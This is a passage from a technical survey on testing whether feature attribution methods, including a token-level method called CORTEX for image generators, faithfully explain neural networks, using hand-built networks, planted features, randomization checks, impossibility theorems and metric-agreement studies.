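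Suppose CORTEX gives a high rank to a token on the black cap of a generated goldfinch. The tester can rerun the generator up to that position with the same random numbers, draw that one token under the label "house finch", and switch back to "goldfinch" for the rest. Before the test, the tester might predict in writing that the cap will lose its black in most redraws while the wings and branch stay the same, and that the change will be larger than when lower-ranked tokens are redrawn. Those lower-ranked tokens should come from the same row of the grid, so that generation order doesn't determine the result.

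Testing several top-ranked tokens together is harder. CORTEX ranks the tokens in the finished picture, but the bird may move once the predictor starts to redraw. A token position that showed the wing in the original may then show leaves. The tester could change one token at a time, or measure the cap wherever it appears, but the explanation of the original picture no longer identifies which tokens matter in the new one.

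## Tests in which the right answer is known

An intervention measures the effect of changing a token, but it doesn't give a complete list of the tokens an explanation should name. Researchers can get such a list by designing a network, or its training data, so that only certain parts of the input can matter. An explanation that marks any other part is then wrong. Most of this work tests explanations of image classifiers and dates from before 2025, but researchers could use its methods to test token explanations.

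### Setting a network's weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. The network names the colour that covers the most pixels in a picture with several coloured patches on a plain background. One part detects each colour, and the next counts its pixels.

The detector is built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For a whole number $x$, the function

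$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}(x)$ from $I_{>N-1}(x)$ therefore gives 1 only when $x$ is exactly $N$. With one such detector each for a pixel's red, green and blue values, the network computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For a shade of orange with the values 255, 127 and 0, a matching pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with one wrong value gives 0.

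Every pixel in the coloured patches counts equally, and the background doesn't count at all, so the right answer is known for each pixel. Let $g_j$ be 1 if pixel $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and let $a_j$ be the attribution method's score for it, scaled to between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues measure

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

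Suppose a picture has two relevant pixels with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, and two irrelevant ones with scores of 0.3 and 0. Precision is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.80, and recall is 1.2 / 2 = 0.60. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.69. A method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5. One failure refutes the claim that a method works on every network of this kind, but a pass doesn't prove it.

| Method | Main failure |
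|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for neural networks) | Found the relevant pixels, but confused those that raise the score with those that lower it |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | Failed when black stood for "nothing there", but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on which algorithm divided the picture into segments |
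| ExPerturb (a search for the mask that matters most) | Marked many irrelevant pixels along with the relevant ones |

The second row raises a concern about comparing CORTEX with integrated gradients, which would need a neutral codebook vector to start from. Nobody knows the true neutral vector for a token map, and in this network the difference between a black and a dark grey starting point was enough to turn a pass into a failure.

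Zhang and colleagues also used their network to test the tests. They added channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and feed random signals into the pixel counter, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to off-distribution inputs. They then ranked attribution methods with three common tests and correlated each ranking with the ranking from the known answers. (Sensitivity-N, the third test, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes in proportion to their total attribution.)

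| Correlation with the true ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network responds erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the erratic responses, the insertion test was useless. The deletion test, which is the most similar to CORTEX's masking test, was still somewhat useful. The size of these effects depends on how Zhang and colleagues designed the erratic channels, so the figures may not match those for a trained judge. The study also does not cover transformers.

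### Regions that cannot affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used trained networks but controlled which parts of a picture could affect the output. They joined four photographs into a two-by-two grid, using only those the classifier had labelled with at least 99 per cent confidence.

In an older form of this test, the classifier processes the whole grid, and an explanation of "goldfinch" should put its positive scores in the goldfinch's quarter. The measure is the share of all positive scores that fall there, which would be 25 per cent if the method spread them evenly. A low share doesn't prove an error, however, because if another quarter shows a similar bird, the classifier may be using that bird's features too. Rao and colleagues show this happening with two breeds of dog.

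DiFull runs each quarter of a four-photograph grid through the network separately and gives each quarter its own output. The other three photographs therefore can't influence the score for the top-left one, so a method that assigns them any importance for that score is wrong. The grid has a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that mark a class wherever it appears, and Grad-CAM marked both photographs.

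Gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but only because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. CORTEX would pass a similar test of its extractor for the same reason. DiFull also can't show which pixels matter within the connected quarter.

A variant for generated pictures would be harder to pass. A tester could join the top half of one token map to the bottom half of another, choosing the two labels independently, and train an extractor to predict the top half's label. The extractor would receive the whole map as input, but the bottom half would contain no information about that label, so any token there that the explanation ranked highly would be an error.

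Rao and colleagues also found that some well-known differences between attribution methods come from where in the network people apply them. Testers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where it has to explain only the final steps of the computation, and integrated gradients at the pixels, where it has to explain the whole computation. When both were applied at the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients located the right quarter about as well as Grad-CAM.

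Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and saw the same trends. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's score backwards through the network according to a set of rules. LRP did well at every depth, but its results depended heavily on the choice of rules.

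CORTEX starts from the codebook vectors, a judge's gradients start from the pixels, and LoCo's scores come from inside the predictor, so a difference in results between any two of them could reflect the starting point instead of the quality of the method.

### Features planted in the training data

Planting a feature in the training data is easier than setting weights by hand, but the trained network may not use the feature. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures while using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation would have left out the central objects, but a tester who assumed the network used both would have given it a lower score for omitting them.

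Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced this risk by making the planted feature the only way to reach the correct answer. They placed two ImageNet pictures side by side in random order, one from a group of five classes (including espresso) and one from another five (including baboon). The label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by finding that picture and ignoring the other. In the examples they show, two gradient methods marked both pictures before this training and only the espresso after it.

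FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A tester can remove one part, redraw the scene without leaving a hole, and measure how the classifier's score changes. The explanation should give the most importance to the parts whose removal changes the score most. This measures what the network uses instead of assuming what it has learned, but it only tests whole parts, so it can't check finer detail.

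### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Researchers can also create a case in which they know the explanation should change, even if they don't know what it should be. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new importance map with the original at each stage. If the map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

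The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess the labels of new pictures. An explanation that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't depend on the relationship between pictures and labels.

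Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. On the first test, its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which can produce a convincing outline of a bird without a trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. When Adebayo and colleagues kept them, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. When they took absolute values, much of the similarity remained, and the bird's outline was still visible. CORTEX's importance score also discards signs, so it could hide the same kind of change. But CORTEX averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the maps from a method of that kind changed substantially in the label test.

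*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled the weights of a vision transformer designed to be interpretable and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that.

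### Why a changed map is weak evidence

A method that returned random noise would produce a different map every time and so pass both tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for SSIM, a common measure of similarity between pictures. One factor in SSIM for two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

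where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a small area, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. If an informative method's maps keep a covariance of 0.5 after scrambling, the factor is 0.50. For two unrelated maps of noise it is 0.005, which looks like a far better result.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, scrambling the layers above can't make that patch affect the output. Networks with shortcut connections preserve even more, because the shortcuts carry signals around the scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of a ResNet-34, the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so it was correct for the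 map to stay similar.

Strong signals also tend to persist when the layers above them are scrambled. For example, one group of units may have signals that are all at least 10 times as strong as any in a second group of the same size. If a unit in the next layer receives random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a positive sum. Maps therefore continue to show the regions that strongly activate the lower layers.

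These effects help to explain why guided backpropagation fails the scrambling test but clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced the top-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. The blurring test has its own problems with strange inputs, so it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to detect whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

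Yona and Greenfeld raise a different objection. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, so similar maps would be correct for both. Guided backpropagation, which fails the test on ordinary pictures, passed it on their specially designed tasks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish methods. How testers choose the random weights can also matter, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

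### Scrambling the extractor and changing the generator

The first test for CORTEX is to scramble the extractor and compare its top 20 tokens for a picture with those from the trained extractor. Two random lists of 20 from 256 positions share 1.6 tokens on average. An overlap of 12 would suggest that CORTEX finds tokens that stand out for reasons other than what the extractor learned, such as their position in the grid or the length of their codebook vectors.

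A low overlap between the trained and scrambled extractors' lists is informative only if CORTEX's lists are stable without scrambling. To check this, the tester should repeat the calculation with fresh noise and train a second extractor on the same data from different starting weights. If two properly trained extractors share 15 of their top 20 tokens, while a trained and a scrambled one share 2, the ranking depends on what the extractor has learned. If the trained extractors also share only 2, the ranking may be mostly noise.

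The label test requires training an extractor on the same token maps with shuffled labels. Memorizing a million random labels would be slow, so a tester could use a few thousand maps and train the comparison extractor on those same maps with their true labels.

Neither test involves the generator. CORTEX computes its scores from only the extractor and a picture's codebook vectors, so once these are fixed, replacing all the weights in the predictor and the decoder would not change the scores. CORTEX's explanations depend on the generator only through the pictures it has already produced. If two generators produced the same token maps with the same probabilities but by different internal steps, their explanations would be the same, apart from chance differences in sampling and training.

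Testing whether an explanation depends on the generator requires changing the generator, producing a new set of token maps and training a new extractor on them. The test is more informative if it changes one thing whose effect on the right explanation is known in advance. Scrambling the predictor completely would make the test too easy to pass, because the pictures would be meaningless and any explanation would change.

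### A planted mark for a generator

A planted mark would make such a change possible. The following design is a proposal.

One test uses photographs of a single bird species, split at random into class A and class B. The tester adds a small blue disc to every picture in class A, at a random position where it fits inside one 16 by 16 patch, and an orange disc of the same size to every picture in both classes. Apart from chance differences between the two halves, only the blue disc distinguishes the classes. The orange disc is there to detect explanations that pick whatever stands out.

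1. Train an encoder, codebook and decoder on these pictures, and then a small row-by-row predictor that receives the label A or B.
2. Encode copies of the same photographs with and without the blue disc, and list the codes that appear mainly when it is present. This is the answer key.
3. Generate new pictures and check that the blue disc nearly always appears under label A and hardly ever under label B.
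4. Train an extractor on the generated token maps, run CORTEX and its baselines on further pictures, and compare their lists with the key.

The third step is needed because a network can ignore part of what its designers planted, as Zhang and colleagues found. The second step may produce several codes, because the encoder's output depends on the surroundings and interchangeable codes may all draw the same disc. An explanation could therefore find the disc in every picture but list only some of its codes, so the tester should score positions and codes separately.

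A random ranking would put the blue disc's token first in 0.4 per cent of pictures and among the first five in 2 per cent. An explanation based on visual contrast would do much better, but it would choose the orange disc about as often as the blue one. CORTEX should choose the blue disc nearly every time.

In this version, the same token matters to both the extractor and the generator. In a second version, different tokens can matter to each. Each picture now has one disc near the top and one near the bottom. The top disc is blue in 90 per cent of class A pictures and 10 per cent of class B pictures, and orange otherwise. The bottom disc always matches its colour.

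A row-by-row predictor reaches the top disc first. The label helps to determine its colour, and the bottom disc then only has to match. If both discs are blue, their contributions to an ideal extractor's log odds for A over B are

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2 \quad \text{(top)}, \qquad \log\frac{1}{1} = 0 \quad \text{(bottom)}$$

The extractor receives the finished map, in which the two discs carry identical information, so it may learn to use either. If it uses only the bottom disc, CORTEX will explain the extractor correctly but misidentify the source of the label's influence. The tester can confirm that the bottom disc depends on the top one by changing the top disc during generation and checking that the bottom disc changes to match. Training ten extractors from different starting weights would show how often CORTEX's answer depends on which disc the extractor learned to use.

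Passing this test would be limited evidence that token explanations are faithful for real concepts, because a disc may need only one token, while a goldfinch involves many. Failing it would be more informative because the case is so easy.

### Counting the doctors

CORTEX's results on bias can be tested without a new generator, because people can count what the pictures show. Under the neutral prompt for a doctor, DALL-E mini's pictures contained an average of 8.55 "white doctor" codes and 2.32 "black doctor" codes, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the pictured doctors were white or black.

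They also report a gender gap, with 8.27 "male" codes per picture and 3.43 "female" ones. As with skin colour, they highlight the setting with the largest ratio of the three they tried. For gender, that is the top 10 tokens from each training picture. With the top 20, the figures are 5.65 and 3.45.

Their measure of effect size is also ambiguous. They report a Cliff's delta of 0.456 for skin colour. On the usual definition, a randomly chosen picture's "white doctor" count would exceed a randomly chosen picture's "black doctor" count 73 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. But the formula in their appendix omits a factor of two, and if they used it as printed, the figure would be 96 per cent.

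One set of codes may also be more common than the other in hospital pictures of any kind. Two invented scenarios show how large this problem could be.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pictures that show a white doctor | 50% | 95% |
| "White doctor" codes in a picture of a white doctor | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| "White doctor" codes in a picture of a black doctor | 8.10 | 0.00 |
| "Black doctor" codes in a picture of a black doctor | 2.84 | 8.40 |
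| "Black doctor" codes in a picture of a white doctor | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Average counts under the neutral prompt | 8.55 and 2.32 | 8.55 and 2.32 |

Both scenarios give exactly the published averages, but in the first the model draws equal numbers of white and black doctors. Even if nine out of ten doctors in the first scenario were black, the counts would still be 8.19 and 2.74, which would look like a strong bias towards white doctors. The extractor's accuracy of 99.95 per cent doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the whole token maps are easy to tell apart, not that these 20 codes are.

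Yang and colleagues already have the pictures needed to correct for base frequencies, since they generated 10,000 for each of the two explicit prompts. Let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the average numbers of "white doctor" codes in pictures of white and black doctors, and $W$ the average under the neutral prompt. If the neutral pictures are a mixture of the same two kinds, the share that show a white doctor is

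$$p = \frac{W - w_0}{w_1 - w_0}$$

This gives 50 per cent in the first scenario and 95 per cent in the second. The "black doctor" codes provide a second estimate, which should agree with the first. If it doesn't, the neutral pictures probably differ from the explicit ones in other ways, such as the background.

People could then check the estimate by looking at a random sample of the neutral pictures, without seeing the code counts, and recording the doctor's apparent skin colour and gender, with "can't tell" as an option. If 380 of 400 doctors looked white, the share would be 95 per cent, give or take about 2 points. This check would establish the bias without relying on CORTEX and show whether the corrected code counts give the right answer.

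A sample with only a few black doctors varies too little for the human count to show whether the codes track the person in each picture. To test this, a tester could check that each picture from the two explicit prompts matches its prompt, then mix the pictures in known proportions, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent white doctors. As the share of white doctors grew, the "white doctor" count would rise only from 8.19 to 8.91 in the first scenario, but from 0.90 to 8.10 in the second.

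## What theory proves and whether the metrics agree

A mathematical proof can cover a whole family of attribution methods, whereas a case with a known answer tests explanations of one network at a time. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions about a network. Researchers usually choose between methods by scoring them with deletion curves and other metrics, but those metrics often rank the same methods differently.

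### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how a model's output behaves near one input, such as whether slightly more yellow would raise a picture's "goldfinch" score. The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties.

- **Completeness.** The scores $\Phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some reference inputs, such as a black picture: $\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
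- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The proof also assumes that some reference inputs have a value for the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It further assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions.

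With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. The four invented models below score a picture by its amount of yellow, which is 0.6 in the picture and 0.2 in the reference. Each model's score changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Score at 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |
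| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Score falls |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Score falls |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near the picture. D behaves identically to B there but has a different attribution, which is positive even though more yellow would lower D's score.

Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 0 answers "the score rises" with probability $h$. The user is right with probability $h$ for model A and $1-h$ for model B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours and any attribution value, so no rule for reading the attributions is reliable for every model.

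This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For the simple models $f(z) = az^n - z$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $z = 1$ disagrees with the slope for at least 28 per cent of models. (The proof relies on reference inputs with a mean of zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.)

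They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed the direction and size of a feature's local effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than chance on the three image datasets. The features in those image datasets were single pixels, so the result may not apply to tokens, which affect much larger areas.

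### Asking the network directly

The theorem doesn't rule out answering a precise question by running the network. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user asks whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ above the current value. If it does, the output must differ from its current value over at least $\varepsilon/L$ of that interval. The probability that $n$ random trials all miss the change is therefore at most

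$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, twenty trials miss it about 1 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result of this kind and show that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive models without false alarms.

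Tokens make the single-feature case simpler because each position can hold only a limited number of codes. If 973 codes are in use, a tester can try all 972 replacements at a position, or 248,832 for a whole picture, and decode each result. This shows whether any single replacement lowers a judge's score by more than 0.1 while the other tokens stay the same. Testing every pair of positions this way would take about 31 billion runs, so a quick ranking is still useful for choosing which combinations to test.

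### Whether the theorem applies to CORTEX

The theorem doesn't cover CORTEX because averaged gradients aren't complete. If the output is $2z$, the input is 3 and the reference is 0, a complete attribution must be 6, but the gradient is 2 no matter how many noisy copies CORTEX averages over. CORTEX also takes absolute values, so its scores can't add up to a negative number, as completeness would require when the extractor gives the picture a lower probability than the reference.

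CORTEX may still be unreliable even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. Replacing the extractor's probability $f$ for "goldfinch" with $1-f$ would leave every importance score unchanged, so a user can't tell from the scores whether a small change would raise or lower the probability.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Replacing one code with another is usually a much larger change, so this guarantee doesn't help CORTEX much. Their impossibility theorem would apply to CORTEX if it switched to integrated gradients, but the switch wouldn't necessarily make it worse at predicting the effect of masking, which is also a large change.

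*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no full ranking of them can be both stable across equally good models and faithful to each model. This is because the models can rank those features in opposite orders. For example, if a goldfinch's head and wing both identify the species, one extractor may rely on the head and another on the wing. An explanation can stay stable by leaving the two tied, but a top-20 list may have to include one and leave out the other.

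### Whether a metric ranks methods consistently

When the correct explanations aren't known, researchers can't measure a metric's accuracy directly, but they can check whether its results are consistent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used statistics from psychological testing to do this. They trained a convolutional network to 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector on each of the 10,000 test pictures.

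They treated each picture as a rater and measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows the results for removing 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each order, and for a third metric, the correlation between a pixel's importance and the drop in the network's output when only that pixel is changed.

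| Metric | Average-colour fill | Random-colour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels removed first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least important pixels removed first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correlation for single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the highest value is well below 0.65, and it falls to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods.

The metrics also disagreed. Across pictures, scores on the single-pixel metric had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with scores from removing the most important pixels first, and slightly negative correlations with scores from removing the least important first. The overall ranking of methods reversed between the two orders of removal. The edge detector, which does not use the network at all, was among the best methods when the least important pixels were removed first.

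A low alpha doesn't make an average over many pictures unreliable. If one method beats another on 55 per cent of pictures, a single picture gives almost no evidence of which is better, but over 10,000 independent pictures the lead is ten standard errors. The low values are therefore a bigger problem for judging the explanation of a single picture than for Yang and colleagues' averages over 50,000 pictures. Tomsett and colleagues also caution that they tested only one network and one dataset, so their results show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

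Later studies support that caution. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes training the classifier differently to make the rankings more reliable. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on four models that read documents, using 17 metrics. They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics but judged two metrics unreliable. These models differ too much from image generators to show whether the metrics would agree for CORTEX, but the results do show that the low agreement Tomsett and colleagues found isn't universal.

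Even a metric that ranks methods consistently may not agree with other metrics. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applies similar checks to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty. One metric ranked methods very consistently across inputs (0.862 on a table of wine data and 0.847 on handwritten digits), but its scores barely correlated with another metric's.

### Rankings across models, datasets and protocols

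A ranking of attribution methods can be stable on one network but change on another. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built a benchmark called Meta-Rank to measure this. They tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets, though not in every combination. With two orders of pixel removal, most important first and least important first, this gave 26 cases. They compared the rankings from 18 of them, counting a correlation above 0.8 as strong.

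| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The rankings hardly changed between checkpoints of the same network during training, so the variation isn't simply random. Filling the gaps with the noisy linear method didn't solve the problem, since none of the correlations were strong in a test on four cases. Rong and colleagues' improved correlations of 0.58 and 0.61 between the two orders of removal wouldn't count as strong here either, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

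The threshold is strict for only eight methods. The rank correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/84$, where $d$ is the change in each method's rank. If one method drops from first to fifth and four others each move up one place, $\sum d^2$ is 20 and the correlation is 0.76. One method that works poorly on one network can therefore prevent a strong correlation, even if the others stay in the same order.

Duan and colleagues also combine all the cases into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they compute the share $p$ of cases in which one beats the other, convert it to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and use these to give each method an overall score. The gradient multiplied by the input scores highest at 2.32, followed by integrated gradients at 2.07. If the scores match the pairwise results, this gap of 0.25 means that the leader beat the runner-up in about 15 of 26 cases, which could easily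 be chance.

Integrated gradients can do well on pixel-removal tests and still fail to answer the questions Bilodeau and colleagues studied, because removing a pixel is a large change and those questions were about small ones.

### Noise, different questions or a flawed metric

Suppose one metric favours CORTEX and another favours occlusion. There are three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

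The disagreement may be noise, in which case it should shrink as the tester adds pictures, random fills and newly trained extractors. The intervals for paired comparisons show whether one method's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. If both metrics have narrow intervals and still favour different methods, more data won't resolve the disagreement.

The metrics may also measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes eight metrics in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what kind of change counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that most disagreement comes from these choices rather than from measurement error.

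Suppose a judge gives a picture 0.90 for "goldfinch", and one explanation marks the head while another marks the body. The score is 0.85 with only the head visible and 0.80 with only the head hidden, because the wing also identifies the species. It is 0.30 with only the body visible and 0.40 with only the body hidden. The head is the better explanation if the marked region should be enough to recognize the bird, but the body is better if hiding the region should lower the score most. Both measurements are valid, so the tester has to decide which claim the explanation makes.

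The fill can likewise change what a test measures. Suppose a model outputs $3a + b$ and the input is $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $b$ matters more. If each is instead lowered by 0.5, the output falls by 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so $a$ matters more. The gradient multiplied by the input ranks them correctly for the first change, and the plain gradient does so for the second.

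In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that, for linear models, filling with zeros favours integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding noise favours plain and smoothed gradients. When they compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill. CORTEX's smoothed gradient may therefore be better suited to small disturbances than to the masking test that Yang and colleagues used.

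Finally, one metric may not measure what it is supposed to, and the insertion test is a possible example. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were more stable across fills than those of the deletion test, but that 80 per cent of its score came from steps where the pictures were strongly off-distribution. They suggest that it gives higher scores to methods that quickly make the picture look normal again. If so, its stability is not evidence that it measures faithfulness.

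The best way to find such a flaw is to test the metric on a model whose correct explanation is known. Zhang and colleagues used a hand-built network to find the flaw in the insertion test. Scoring a deliberately bad explanation can also help. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes an absurd attribution called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing metrics. Similarly, an explanation that marks nearly the whole picture will pass a metric that checks only whether the marked part is enough for recognition.

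However, a good score for a crude method doesn't always reveal a flaw. An edge detector may correctly indicate that the classifier doesn't need a patch of blank sky. In that case, its high score shows that the test was too easy to tell whether an explanation reflects the network or only the picture.

### What an average can hide

Averaging ranks to settle a disagreement between metrics can mislead when one of the metrics is flawed. Here are invented ranks for three methods, where 1 is best. The third metric is flawed because it gives high scores to clumped masks wherever they are.

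| Method | Damage when hidden | Recognition when shown alone | Flawed metric | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Method C has the best average rank, but its only first place comes from the flawed metric. Without that metric, all three methods have an average rank of 2.00. This tie is misleading because A is best at finding what is necessary for the judge's decision, while B is best at finding what is sufficient for it.

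Noise can also change the winner. If A and C are almost level when shown alone, a new sample of pictures might swap their ranks of 3 and 2. A would then average 1.67 and C 2.00, although no method had changed. Averaging over more pictures for the same question would reduce this problem, but averaging over different questions would not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

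### When a method optimizes the score that judges it

EAGLE had an advantage on the insertion and deletion tests because it searches for rankings that do well on them. Saifullah and colleagues found occlusion the most faithful method overall, but it has a milder form of the same advantage. It ranks features by replacing them and measuring the change in the output, which is close to what removal metrics do.

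This is fine if the user only wants to know the score. Someone who asks which 20 patches would lower ResNet18's score most when covered with grey should search for those patches. The reasoning becomes circular when the user treats the drop as evidence for something else, such as which tokens the generator relied on, because the search would have found a damaging set of patches whether or not the generator relied on them.

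For CORTEX's codebook search, a high probability from the extractor would show only that the search worked. Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity by using judges that took no part in the search. Judges trained on photographs from other sources would be even more independent, because they would be less likely to share the extractor's mistakes.

A separate judge can still overstate a method's lead if researchers also use its results to choose the method's settings. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of CORTEX that are all exactly as good as the baseline method. If each measured lead has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and the errors are independent, the best version will appear to lead by about 0.9 points on average, even though its expected lead on new pictures is zero. The team should therefore choose the extractor, the noise level and the number of top tokens using one judge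 and one set of pictures, then report the result using a new judge and a different set of pictures.

Picard and colleagues point out that a tester could pick the fill that favours a particular method. Saifullah and colleagues describe a way to choose fills without looking at any explanation. They replace a random 10 to 80 per cent of the features with each candidate fill and measure how well the model still performs. A tester could do the same for token maps before running CORTEX.

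Fixing the rest of the test in advance would remove most of the tester's remaining freedom to adjust it. Before generating the final test pictures, the tester would write down the claim, the classes, the masking budgets, the fill, the judges, the main metric and how large a lead would count as success. The plan should also include an edge detector and a mask borrowed from another picture as baselines, and state what the tester will conclude if either does as well as CORTEX.
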